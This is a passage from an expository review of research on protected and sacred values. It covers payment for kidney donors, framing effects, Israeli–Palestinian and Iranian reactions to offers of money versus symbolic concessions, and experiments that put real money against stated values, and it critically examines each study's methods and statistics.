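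Support depended heavily on who paid. When a public agency paid, support rose from 64 percent with no extra transplants to 77 percent with the largest increase in transplants. When the patient paid, it rose only from 49 to 63 percent. Changing the payer had about as much effect on support as a 57-percentage-point increase in transplants. People's main worry about patients paying was unfairness to other patients. The agency would allocate kidneys by criteria such as medical urgency and time on the waiting list, so changing the payer also changed who might get a kidney.

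Replacing cash with tax credits or vouchers is closer to renaming the same payment. People had more moral concerns about cash, but neither the form nor the amount of payment reliably affected whether they supported the system. If the word "cash" made these payments taboo, people should have supported the less market-like versions more.

Across all eight systems, an average of 57 percent supported payment even when it would bring no extra transplants, which is much more support than Tetlock's organ markets received. It is hard to say why, because Elias and colleagues asked different people at a different time, explained the kidney shortage in detail before asking, and described regulated systems instead of a market in general.

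The researchers also tested whether people would give up money for their views. Participants could earn an extra dollar by letting the researchers give a dollar to a foundation that favors expanding payments to donors. Among those who had opposed payment at every level, 21.4 percent agreed, compared with 42.9 percent of everyone else. Stated opposition was therefore somewhat related to behavior. But most of the other participants turned down the dollar too, so a refusal doesn't identify someone with an absolute objection.

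### Describing outcomes as gains or losses

Some redescriptions change only whether an outcome sounds like a gain or a loss. In a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One program will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first program, most people choose the gamble.

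Tanner and Medin used this form for their choices between acting and doing nothing, describing the outcomes as either gains or losses. The table shows how often students with few protected values and students with many chose to act.

| Description | Result of acting | Few protected values | Many protected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Certain | 69% | 80% |
| Gains | Risky | 13% | 56% |
| Losses | Certain | 31% | 69% |
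| Losses | Risky | 69% | 58% |

Students with few protected values reversed their preferences in the usual way, choosing certainty when they read about gains and risk when they read about losses. Those with many protected values tended to act however the choice was described, as people might if they were following a rule about what they must do. However, only 21 students had few protected values and 31 had many, divided among four versions of the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

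A larger follow-up found that protected values do not always prevent framing effects. Tanner, Medin and Iliev (2007), in *Influence of deontological versus consequentialist orientations on act choices and framing effects*, ran an online experiment with 248 people, mostly from Switzerland and Germany. They separately measured how much people cared about duties and about consequences, and found almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.03). People with strong protected values who cared little about consequences were again unaffected by the wording. Those who cared a lot about consequences showed large framing effects, even if they had strong protected values. The effects appeared in the environmental problems but not in one about sick elderly people.

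The researchers suspect that the students who resisted framing in the first study also cared little about consequences, but nobody had measured this. If they are right, people resist this kind of wording when they pay little attention to the outcomes it describes.

Some changes of description would still affect them. Someone with a rule against selling organs can ignore whether a doctor talks about survivors or deaths, because the rule doesn't depend on the numbers. But she has to consider whether a payment to a donor is a price or compensation for lost wages, because her rule forbids the first and may allow the second.

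### Whether it is still the same exchange

Decision theorists generally hold that a rational person's preferences shouldn't depend on how her options are described. By that standard, someone whose answer to Tversky and Kahneman's problem changes with the wording has made a mistake, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths. Most people don't notice that the two versions are equivalent, and tend to revise their answers when someone points it out.

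A person can know that two descriptions refer to the same act and still feel differently about them. In Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, the Greek fleet is stuck without wind, and a prophet says that Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis before it can sail. Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess than fail his fleet, and would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter. He knows that obeying the goddess and murdering his daughter are the same act. Both descriptions are true, and each emphasizes a reason that the other does not, so his conflicting reactions may be reasonable.

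Even if they are, Agamemnon still has to decide whether to kill her, and he can't do it under one description and refrain under the other. So defending his mixed feelings doesn't settle which of his two preferences should count, and it would be arbitrary to go with whichever description he heard last.

Many of the exchanges in these studies changed when their descriptions did. Giving a kidney to the patient with the most urgent need is a different exchange from giving it to the patient who pays for it. Spending Robert's million dollars on equipment that will save other children is also different from spending most of it on raises. Someone who changes her answer after learning such facts may not have changed her values.

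With the town's forest, the company could first give both descriptions the same facts, including what the hospital would do and whether the town could pay for it some other way. It could then show people the two versions side by side and ask again. People who had rejected "selling the trees" because they didn't know about the hospital could now accept for a good reason, and those who had accepted only because the offer didn't sound like a sale could refuse.

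## Money and symbolic concessions in political disputes

In experiments with Israelis and Palestinians, adding money to an offer made people with absolute values angrier, though it should have made them like the offer more, or made no difference if they truly would not sell. A gesture from the other side that brought them no material gain, such as an apology, made them less angry.

### Three versions of a peace deal

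In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to people with a great deal at stake. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with the Islamist groups Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The settlers answered in August 2005, a few days before Israel withdrew from Gaza, so giving up land was a pressing issue for them.

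Everyone opposed the compromises in the deals, but only some were absolutists. Among the settlers, 46 percent said the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Among the students, 54 percent took the same stand on both Jerusalem and the right of return, the claim of Palestinian refugees to go back to the homes they lost in 1948 in what is now Israel. More than 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

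Each participant read one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. One of the settlers' deals had these versions:

- **Deal alone:** Israel "would give up 99% of Judea and Samaria" (the West Bank) and would not absorb any refugees. There would be a Jewish state and a Palestinian state.
- **With an incentive:** The terms were the same, but the United States would also give Israel "1 billion dollars a year for 100 years."
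- **With a symbolic concession:** There was no money, but the Palestinians would renounce the right of return, which the deal described as "sacred to them."

Five other deals followed the same plan.

| Participants | Compromise by their own side | Added incentive | Symbolic concession by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Recognize the right of return as legitimate, without taking in refugees | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Recognize the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
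| Students | Recognize the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | $1 billion a year for 10 years from Israel | Recognize the Palestinians' right to a state and apologize for all wrongs done to them |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for 10 years from Israel | Formally give up Israel's sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States and Europe | Give up Israel's sacred right to the West Bank |
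| Refugees | Recognize the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle refugees only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Symbolically recognize the right of return as legitimate |

### How absolutists reacted

Participants who were not absolutists reacted as an economist would expect. The added incentive made them less angry and less supportive of violence against the deal. Among absolutists, it increased both. This contrast appeared in all the experiments with settlers and students, with P values of at most 0.0025 for outrage and 0.0065 for violence. (A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really no effect.)

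The article describes these tests as comparing absolutists with everyone else. Part of the difference arose because the others became less angry, so the results are weaker evidence that absolutists became angrier than they appear. Absolutist refugees showed the same pattern, but there were few non-absolutist refugees to compare them with.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The table gives the P values for their average reactions, along with the change in the odds of an extreme reaction.

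| Absolutists | Less outrage: P at most | Less support for violence: P at most | Extreme reaction | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.0075 | None given | Intense anger and disgust | 0.518 |
| Settlers | 0.0025 | 0.06 | Intense support for a violent response | 0.25 |
| Refugees | 0.0045 | 0.007 | Joy at hearing of a suicide attack | 0.519 |

The P values come from one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction and so give half the P value of an ordinary two-tailed test. Most of these results would stay below the usual cutoff of 0.05 if their P values were doubled. The exception is the settlers' average support for violence, which has a P value of 0.06 even before doubling.

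The odds of a reaction are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 30 percent of absolutist students were intensely angry at the deal alone. Multiplying their odds by 0.518 would bring that down to about 18 percent. The same starting figure for the settlers' support for violence would fall to about 10 percent. All three changes in odds were statistically significant. (The settlers' published P value of 0.003 doesn't match the test statistic beside it, which implies about 0.009, but either would do.)

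### What the anger shows

Refusing money does not mean that someone puts an infinite value on land. Ginges and colleagues make this point, since people can apparently rank their sacred values and trade one for another. Infinite value would not predict anger at offers of money either. If losing the West Bank is infinitely bad, then losing it and receiving a billion dollars a year is equally bad.

A ban on trading sacred values for money explains why people refuse payment better than a ban on all compromise does. A settler may take a payment as a suggestion that her homeland is for sale, yet she might still give up the land for something she did not see as a price. In laboratory studies, participants condemned a hospital director for merely considering a trade between money and a sacred value.

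However, in two of the six deals the incentive was a life of peace, and the settlers' version of that deal backfired too. Perhaps absolutists see any benefit to themselves as a bribe. They may also have taken the offer as a threat, because promising safety in return for giving up a right implies that the violence will otherwise continue.

The experiments don't show that larger bribes cause more offense, because each deal came with either one fixed incentive or none. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2011), in *Psychology out of the Laboratory*, describe a 2005 survey that did vary the amount. Palestinians judged whether the family of a "martyr" should receive compensation of 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. The larger the sum, the less acceptable they found it. But the family in the scenario was asking for the money, so respondents may have thought a family demanding a million dinars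 was greedy. The pattern was also the same whether or not respondents approved of suicide attacks.

Calmer reactions to symbolic concessions do not show that people would accept the deals. The researchers measured anger, disgust and support for violence, and someone can be less angry about a deal and still vote against it. Some of the violence figures were participants' predictions of how much their own side would support violent opposition. The deals were also hypothetical, so no participant had to turn down real money or live with the terms.

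The concessions may also have had practical value. Ginges and colleagues checked whether the concessions made people more confident that a deal would be "peacefully and successfully implemented", and they did not seem to. According to their 2011 review, a separate test showed that the concessions had no material value for participants. But if Palestinians gave up the right of return, Israel would face one less claim in later negotiations, and a refugee might hope that an Israel that claimed no sacred right to the West Bank would be less likely to retake it. *Contested Ground* (2018), a survey-experiment study of attachment to disputed territory, describes separating material from symbolic motives as a formidable problem.

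Another explanation, from the 2011 review, is that symbolic gestures make people feel less humiliated by the compromise. This could be true even if the gestures also carry practical information.

Finally, the researchers could randomly assign deals to people, but not absolutism. Settlers who believed that God had entrusted the land to them probably differed in many ways from those who had moved there for cheaper housing. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) found that Americans and Palestinians who prayed and worshipped more often tended to have more sacred values, so religious commitment might explain some of the anger that researchers attribute to absolute values. Who counts as an absolutist may also depend partly on what people are asked beforehand. In a small experiment with 56 Americans, those who first answered questions about religion claimed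 15.9 sacred values on average, compared with 13.5 for the others.

### Iran's nuclear program

A newer cause can apparently provoke reactions similar to those over land and holy places, which have centuries of history behind them. Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, asked 75 Iranians, nearly all with university degrees, about a deal in which Iran would give up its nuclear program and the United States would drastically cut military aid to Israel. In the version given to half of them, the European Union would also pay Iran $40 billion.

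Eight of the 75 respondents said that Iran should not stop the program no matter how great the benefits. They predicted that Iranians would be angrier about the deal that included money (P = 0.0008) and would approve of it less (P = 0.054). The money made no difference to the other respondents' predictions. Dehghani and colleagues argue that a small sample can still produce a meaningful result if the effect is large, and that their result fits the earlier findings. But with eight people divided between two deals, one or two unusual respondents could have strongly affected the result.

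In a far larger study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,997 Iranians online, more than half of them living in Iran. They asked 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. Only 14 percent of the energy group and 13 percent of the weapons group gave the absolute answer. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programs. The other versions added either $40 billion for Iran or a threat of further sanctions if Iran refused.

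The money and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers analyzed them together. Among absolutists on nuclear energy, adding either one increased predicted anger (P = 0.013) and reduced approval (P = 0.041 one-tailed, or about 0.08 two-tailed). Other participants reacted about the same way to every version. In the Israeli and Palestinian results, by contrast, people without absolute values welcomed the incentives.

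Participants in both studies said whether the deal seemed misleading, and accounting for their answers did not change the results. This check addresses an alternative explanation, that they were suspicious because a $40 billion gift may look like a trick.

For nuclear weapons, neither money nor sanctions backfired. Participants associated energy more strongly than weapons with national value, religious duty and respect for Iran, and many Iranian religious leaders had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. But only 75 people were absolutists about weapons, so the study could easily have missed a backfire effect among them. A direct test of whether the pattern differed between energy and weapons was not significant for anger (P = 0.067) or approval (P = 0.55).

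Dehghani and colleagues mention a suggestion to make backfiring part of the definition of a sacred value. The main finding, that offering money for sacred values backfires, would then be true by definition.

As real-world confirmation, they also cite Iran's expansion of its nuclear facilities while sanctions tightened. This is weak evidence, because governments may have tightened the sanctions in response to the expansion. Neither Iran study tested an apology or any other symbolic concession by itself.

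### A failure to replicate in Northern Ireland

The 2011 review lists further replications among students at Islamic schools in Indonesia, among Muslims in India over Kashmir, and among Hindus over the Babri Mosque, whose site they regard as the birthplace of the god Ram. Overlapping groups of researchers ran these studies, and the results varied. Sonya Sachdeva, who worked on the Indian research, told DNA India (*In a sacred tug of war*) that people, especially Hindus, accepted symbolic trades over the mosque more than taboo ones. Muslims seemed more willing to concede the land for a mixture of a taboo and a tragic trade-off.

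*Ritual Participation, Sacred Values, Violence and Intergroup Conflict* (Sousa, 2018) reports a test in Northern Ireland, where violence has fallen sharply but sectarian feeling remains strong. The 972 participants included former prisoners and members of paramilitary groups. Unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, considered deals about territory or flags, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland, considered a deal about territory. As before, each deal came alone, with money, or with a symbolic concession.

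The table shows how justified a violent response seemed to the 664 participants who held the issue sacred, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Participants and issue | Deal alone | With money | With a symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unionists, flags | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Unionists, territory | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Nationalists, territory | 5.4 | 5.15 | 4.2 |

Offering money did not noticeably backfire in any group. Unionists' answers were already near the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise. They had plenty of room to soften after a symbolic concession, but did not. Willingness to join peaceful protests also changed little.

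Sousa concludes that none of the differences was significant, but the published tests look wrong. The reported statistics fit a comparison of nine groups, but each deal had only three versions. The answer scale had nine points, so someone may have swapped the variables for deal version and answer. By a rough calculation from other figures in the report, the nationalists' drop from 5.4 to 4.2 would probably be significant in an ordinary test. So the study more clearly fails to replicate the effect of money than the effect of symbolic concessions.

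Sousa suggests that money backfires mainly during intense, violent conflict, when people feel that their group is in danger. Sheikh and colleagues' study of young Palestinians offers some indirect support, because religious practice predicted sacred values more strongly among those who perceived a high threat. But Northern Ireland differs from the West Bank in many other ways, and nobody has yet shown that raising or lowering the threat makes the backfire effect appear or disappear.

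### What leaders said

To see whether negotiators react differently from the people they represent, Atran, Axelrod and Davis put possible trades to Israeli and Palestinian leaders in early 2007 (*Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, 2007). Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the interviewers added substantial American aid for rebuilding, he answered, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an apology would be important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost houses and land.

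Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, was asked whether he would seriously consider a two-state solution along the 1967 borders if all the major Palestinian factions recognized the Jewish people's right to a state. He said yes, but said the Palestinians would have to show they meant it and change their textbooks. He also wanted border adjustments to put Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

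For both men, symbolic concessions could open negotiations but could not replace material terms. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologized for 1948, "then we can talk about negotiating over our right of return". More than 80 percent of the refugees surveyed had said this right could not be traded at all.

Hamad's answer could mean that the absolute refusal was partly a demand for acknowledgment, but it could also be an opening bid. These leaders had reason to ask first for an apology and then for land, especially when speaking to American researchers who briefed White House staff that March. Atran and colleagues say that nothing they heard off the record contradicted the published statements. This makes it less likely that the leaders were posturing for the public, but it does not rule out that they were posturing for the researchers.

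The interviews also give some reason to think that symbolic concessions carry practical information. Ariel Merari, formerly Israel's chief hostage negotiator, said that negotiations have no chance unless each side trusts the other's intentions. Recognition may matter to leaders partly because it is evidence of the other side's intentions.

### Advice for negotiators

Negotiators often leave sacred issues until last or try to get around them with money. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, recommend dealing with them early, because otherwise they can block agreement even on ordinary matters. They cite Israel, which badly needed money in its early years but refused to discuss compensation from West Germany for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so in September 1951. Atran and Axelrod call his speech half-hearted,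 since it claimed that most Germans had abominated the crimes, but it was enough for talks to begin.

Germany paid Israel reparations for a wrong, which is different from offering Israel money to give up a sacred value. The case still shows that a symbolic act can change what a payment means.

An apology can also make matters worse. When U.S. defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld apologized in 2004 for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, he blamed a few wayward soldiers, and many people in the Arab and Muslim world dismissed the apology as insincere. China dismissed Japan's apologies for wartime atrocities after Japan's prime minister visited a shrine whose honored dead include convicted war criminals. Atran and Axelrod therefore advise negotiators to apologize only for what they sincerely regret, try out the wording in private first, and act consistently with the apology afterward.

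Much of their other advice is about reinterpreting a sacred value without renouncing it. During the Second World War, the United States demanded Japan's unconditional surrender, while the Japanese insisted on keeping their emperor. The Americans made clear that he could keep his title and liberty, but still called the surrender unconditional. Similarly, if Palestinians came to take "the holy city of Jerusalem" to mean its Arab suburbs and part of the Temple Mount, Israel might accept a Palestinian capital there.

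Negotiators can also postpone a sacred goal. Hamas's founder, Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, offered Israel a ten-year truce, or *hudna*, if it withdrew from all the land it had captured in 1967. He said at various times that the truce could be renewed for up to a hundred years, though it would never mean recognizing Israel. A Hamas adviser saw no limit to the number of renewals. Many Israelis suspected that Hamas would use the time to prepare an attack.

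People who accept such arrangements have not necessarily traded away their values. Someone who accepts a renewable truce may still believe that the whole land is hers, and someone who redefines Jerusalem may have changed her mind about what the value covers. In both cases, the refusal to trade was compatible with more outcomes than it first appeared.

Atran and Axelrod's historical cases illustrate their advice but can't test it, because they chose the examples after the fact and many other things were happening at the same time. They also wonder whether Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak lost support partly because he was willing to express regret for the suffering of Palestinian refugees. If so, a gesture that calms the other side's absolutists may leave a leader without the power to complete the deal.

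A related problem is that a concession can involve no material loss and still require the side making it to violate one of its own sacred values. In the 2007 experiments, one symbolic concession offered to refugees was Israel's recognition that the right of return was legitimate. Recognizing that same right was the painful compromise in one of the deals presented to settlers.

In May 2007, Atran's team proposed an easier step, in which each side would renounce a falsehood. Hamas would disown the passage in its covenant that cites *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, and Israel would disown the old slogan "a land without people for a people without land." Leaders on both sides acknowledged that such a step by the other could be a psychological breakthrough, but fighting among Palestinians in Gaza halted the discussions.

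*What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review from the same research program, still warns that trying to buy off devoted adversaries could backfire. It also quotes leaders who reject the recognition that a symbolic concession would require. The head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad told Atran and Axelrod in 2009 that he would never accept the existence of Israel, and Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, said in 2023 that there was no such thing as a Palestinian nation. Another 2025 paper, *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes*, reports that public support for a negotiated agreement is falling among both Israelis and Palestinians.

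## Tests with real money and personal cost

The billion dollars in the surveys about peace deals was hypothetical. Other researchers have offered real money for things people say they would never sell, though they could only afford much smaller sums.

### Making honest answers pay

Suppose a woman would sign a statement she disagrees with for $30, but not for less. If a researcher asks for her lowest price and promises to pay it, she has a reason to say $50. A test is incentive-compatible if respondents do best by answering honestly.

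Many experimenters use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) auction, named after the three researchers who introduced it in 1964:

1. The seller names the lowest price she would accept.
2. The experimenter draws an offer at random.
3. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells and receives the full offer. Otherwise there is no sale.

Her asking price determines whether she sells, but not how much she gets, so her best choice is to ask for her true minimum, $30. If she asks for $50 and the offer is $40, she misses a sale she wanted. If she asks for $20 and the offer is $25, she has to sell for less than her minimum.

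A price list works on the same principle. The participant says yes or no to each of several prices, and the experimenter carries out one randomly chosen answer. According to *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2014), the participant does best to answer truthfully because she can't influence the price.

In tests with objects whose cash value everyone knows, few people name the price that would serve them best, although they do ask more for objects that are worth more. In theory, the range of possible offers shouldn't affect the price people name. *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) describes experiments to test whether it does.

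Economists also disagree about how much real stakes matter. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, describes studies that challenge the usual insistence on real stakes because they found no significant difference between real and hypothetical choices for some outcomes. But Smeele (2026) notes that this difference can depend on whether a choice is a moral one, so results for ordinary purchases may not carry over to protected values.

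### Signing away a belief

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) let people sell their stated values at auction. They recruited 43 adults, 32 of whom did most of the experiment in a brain scanner. Participants first read 124 statements one at a time, ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being." The statements formed 62 opposing pairs, and participants then chose the one in each pair that described them. Next, they said whether any amount of money would hypothetically persuade them to change, for example to give up their belief in God for the rest of their lives.

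Participants learned about the auction only at this point. They could name a price from $1 to $100 for each answer or opt out, and a roll of two ten-sided dice set the offer. At the end, they had to sign a printout of their answers, with each answer they had sold replaced by the opposite statement.

On average, participants put 58.6 percent of their answers up for sale. One person offered only 8.1 percent, and at least one offered everything. Most of the time people either asked for $1 or opted out. They were least willing to sell answers about the sanctity of human life, especially the lives of children.

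The sales are weak evidence because the signature didn't commit anyone to anything. An atheist can sign "You believe in God" for $50 and remain an atheist. This also explains why people sold answers more often than they had said they would change a belief or a way of life for hypothetical money, since the auction required only a false signature.

The refusals are harder to dismiss because people turned down money for what was arguably a meaningless piece of paper. Six to 14 months later, 28 of the scanned participants chose between the statements again. They gave the same answer 96.4 percent of the time for values they had refused to sell, and changed their answers more often for the others.

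However, the amounts at stake were tiny. Participants received the average across all their answers, sold and unsold. If unsold answers counted as zero, selling one answer for the full $100 added only about $1.61 to a person's pay, and a typical sale added about 80 cents. Someone who would have signed for $2 but not for less should have opted out. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that averaging made each answer worth little, but participants were told to value each one between $1 and $100, and many may have done that without considering the average.

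The researchers also argue that a ceiling above $100 would have made little difference, because fewer and fewer people named prices as the amounts approached $100. But this pattern covers only people who named a price. Someone who would sign away her faith for $1 million but no less would have opted out, just as an absolutist would.

### What the brain scans add

Berns and colleagues used brain scans to find out whether people treat the values they refuse to sell as rules or as very large benefits. They looked at brain activity when participants first read the statements, before anyone had mentioned money. Statements that participants later refused to trade produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which earlier research had linked to moral judgment, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people retrieve rules. Statements they were willing to trade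 produced more activity in parietal areas associated with weighing costs and benefits.

These results fit Baron and Spranca's theory that protected values are rules about actions. The prefrontal result also held when the researchers excluded statements about illegal acts, so participants weren't just remembering the law.

The evidence from the temporoparietal junction is less independent than it looks. The researchers used participants' later reports of how they had made each choice to find the regions that handle right and wrong. Participants said they had decided on grounds of right and wrong for 73.2 percent of the answers they refused to sell, but for only 27.8 percent of the others. Sorting the statements by these reports therefore produced largely the same two groups as sorting them by refusal to sell, so some agreement between the results was likely.

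A value stored as a rule can also have a price. Someone might think "never lie" as soon as she reads a statement and still lie for $10,000.

### The price of a truthful report

Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, varied the cost of honesty. They asked 261 students at the University of Zurich to play a chief executive announcing a company's earnings. The true figure was 31 cents a share, but the market expected 35, and the students could legally announce 35. Students earned 1.50 Swiss francs (CHF) for announcing the false figure. Each student made the choice at five levels of pay for the true figure, ranging from CHF 0.30 to CHF 1.50.

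| Cost of telling the truth | CHF 0 | CHF 0.30 | CHF 0.60 | CHF 0.90 | CHF 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who told the truth | 82.0% | 52.1% | 31.4% | 23.0% | 21.1% |

The share of honest reports fell as the cost of telling the truth rose. About 60 percent of those who would give up CHF 0.30 to tell the truth would not give up CHF 1.20, then about one US dollar. If everyone either never lied or lied whenever it paid, the share would have been the same at every cost above zero.

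The decline almost stopped after 90 cents. The remaining fifth may include both people who would never lie and people who don't care about a franc.

Gibson and colleagues gave each student a score from 0 to 6 for how strongly they held truthfulness as a protected value, based partly on whether they thought it should never be sacrificed for any benefit. Students with higher scores told the truth more often, and their honesty fell less as telling the truth cost them more money. The researchers estimate that a student at the 75th percentile of scores valued money earned by lying about 21 percent less than money earned honestly, and that a student with the highest possible score valued it 63 percent less. Both estimates assume that the average student valued the two equally.

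By a rough calculation from these estimates, a student with an average score would be as likely to lie as to tell the truth when honesty cost about CHF 0.40. For a student with the top score, the amount would be about CHF 1.90. But the statistical model assumes that anyone will probably lie if honesty costs enough, so it could not have identified a student who would refuse to lie at any price.

The students were also playing a role, and no real shareholders lost money. Eighteen percent announced the false figure even when it earned them nothing extra, so some may have been doing what they thought an executive would do.

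People may also turn down money because they want to look honest. *Preferences for Truthfulness* found no sign of this among students who were paid anonymously, as those who generally tried harder to impress others were no more truthful. But *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2019), which combined data from 90 experimental studies, concluded that people lie surprisingly little and that they want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Schudy, Grundmann and Spantig have since developed a test with real payments that measures the two motives separately for each person. A similar test for other protected values would help separate conviction from concern for reputation.

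### Fifty euros for a mouse

Armin Falk and Nora Szech's 2013 experiment in Bonn, with 787 participants, put an animal's life at stake. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes the simplest condition, in which 124 people saw a picture of a laboratory mouse and a video of how it would be killed. They could take €10 and let the mouse die, or save it by giving up the money. Forty-six percent took the money.

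Another group responded to a price list with offers of up to €50. According to a passage quoted in *Markets Tempt*, 27.1 percent refused even the highest offer. Falk and Szech speculated that people who never sold were following a rule like Kant's, that some things have dignity rather than a price.

Breyer and Weimann report that the price list gave the same results as the simple choice, so about 54 percent of people would refuse €10. About half of those people would sell for €50 or less. If Falk and Szech had stopped at €10, about twice as many people would have seemed unwilling to sell.

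Falk and Szech were mainly interested in markets. In another condition, pairs of participants bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Here 72.2 percent were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

Breyer and Weimann object that shoppers usually face a fixed price, so the individual choice resembled a market more than the bargaining did. They also point out that about the same share of mice died in both conditions (45.9 and 47.7 percent). The conditions also differed in several other ways. For example, participants bargained ten times but made the individual choice only once.

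Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested whether repeating the decision mattered. Each of the 404 decision-makers could receive up to CHF 20, but if they took the money, the researchers would not donate CHF 60 for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some bargained and others decided alone, and each group included people who did so once and people who did so ten times. Repetition made people more willing to take the money, but bargaining did not.

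Part of this effect may come from how the researchers scored repeated choices. Following Falk and Szech, they used the lowest price each person accepted in any round. Someone with a 10 percent chance of accepting in each round has a 65 percent chance of accepting at least once in ten rounds. Researchers testing whether a value has a price must therefore decide whether accepting once in ten rounds is enough to show that it does.

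In every condition of the mouse experiment, some people held out. Of those who bargained in pairs, 22.2 percent never made a deal, compared with 24.1 percent in a larger market. These figures are close to the 27.1 percent who refused €50, although some of the people who never made a deal may simply have asked for too much.

Nobody asked participants beforehand whether they thought it was wrong to kill mice. One reader of Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), who had paid for mousetraps, was puzzled by the moral concern. The mice were also surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed. Participants who knew this could have thought that taking the money only meant not rescuing a mouse, and a rule against killing might allow that.

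### The limits of the budget

The table shows the highest offer in each experiment and how often people refused to sell.

| Experiment | What people had to do for the money | Highest offer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berns and colleagues | Sign a statement they disagreed with | $100, or about $1.61 after averaging | 41.4% of answers |
| Gibson and colleagues | Report false earnings | CHF 1.20 | 21.1% of students |
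| Falk and Szech, price list | Let a mouse die | €50 | 27.1% of participants |

A refusal shows only that a person's price, if she has one, is above the highest offer. The real political donations in Berman and Kupor's study were only a few dollars, and people may turn down such sums for reasons unrelated to a protected value, for instance because the money isn't worth the embarrassment. Researchers also disagree about how much participants care about being paid. To find out, Alston, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2025), in *Leaving Money on the Table*, let people refuse all payment for a survey.

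An experimenter could test larger sums cheaply by offering every participant $50,000 and carrying out the choice of one in a thousand, picked at random. Each person should then answer as if the offer were certain, since her answer matters only if she is picked. But Baron and Leshner's participants often accepted very small risks to their protected values. An absolutist might likewise accept the offer because she expects never to have to act on it.

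### People who give up more than money

Some people sacrifice far more for a cause than any experimenter could offer them. Ginges and colleagues list cases from the Spartans at Thermopylae to the Japanese pilots who crashed their planes into American ships in 1945. Everyone on the winning side of a war benefits from the victory, including those who stayed at home, so a purely selfish person would let others fight and die.

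Dying for a cause sets a much higher minimum on its value to a person than refusing €50 does, but it is still only a minimum. A mother who would die for her child values the child's life above her own, but not necessarily infinitely. Being willing to die for something also doesn't show what else a person would refuse to trade it for. A soldier who would die for his country's territory might still give some of it up to save a thousand children.

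Social pressure can also contribute. The Japanese pilots' commander assured them that refusing would bring no shame or punishment, but he asked them as a group, and all of them stepped forward.

Atran, one of the researchers, interviewed an Indonesian fighter called Farhin and asked what he would do if a rich relative offered his cause a lot of money to cancel or postpone a suicide attack. "I would throw the money in his face," Farhin said. He also said that a martyr who kills a hundred enemies is no better than one who kills ten, as long as his intention is pure. Both answers fit a rule about actions in which quantity doesn't matter. But the offer was hypothetical, and Farhin had been fighting since the 1980s without becoming a martyr.

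Surveys of willingness to die have the same weakness, because respondents risk nothing by choosing a number on a scale. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* reports that 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values. They also answered faster about sacred values, which suggests that they didn't need to deliberate.

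Their brain scans only partly match those of Berns and colleagues. Sacred values again produced less activity in parietal areas, but they also produced less in the inferior frontal gyrus, which covers much of the region where Berns and colleagues had found more. Participants in the Berns study were reading statements, while these participants were rating their willingness to die. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of this research, also cautions that such studies chose participants for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to most people.

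### People who sell and regret it

Someone who violates a value for money may still hold it sincerely. Baron and Leshner distinguish desires from values, which they define as the standards people endorse, after reflection, for judging outcomes. On this definition, someone who takes €10 and lets a mouse die may have given in to a desire that conflicts with her own values.

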